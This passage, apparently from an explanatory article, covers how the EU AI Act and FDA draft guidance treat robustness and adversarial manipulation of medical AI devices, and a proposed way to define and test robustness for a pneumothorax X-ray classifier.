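Regulatory documents name these risks but leave most test details to developers. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be resilient to errors and attempts at manipulation. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists such attacks, which it calls model evasion, among the security threats developers should consider. Neither document sets a standard range of image changes or a pass mark.

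Balli and colleagues quote a 2021 report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which they consider impossible to test. They prefer a definition in which the developer states a range of input changes and how much performance may drop across that range. The specification for the pneumothorax classifier already states the range and defines a failure for each film, so to meet this definition the developer would only have to add the share of films on which the classifier may fail.
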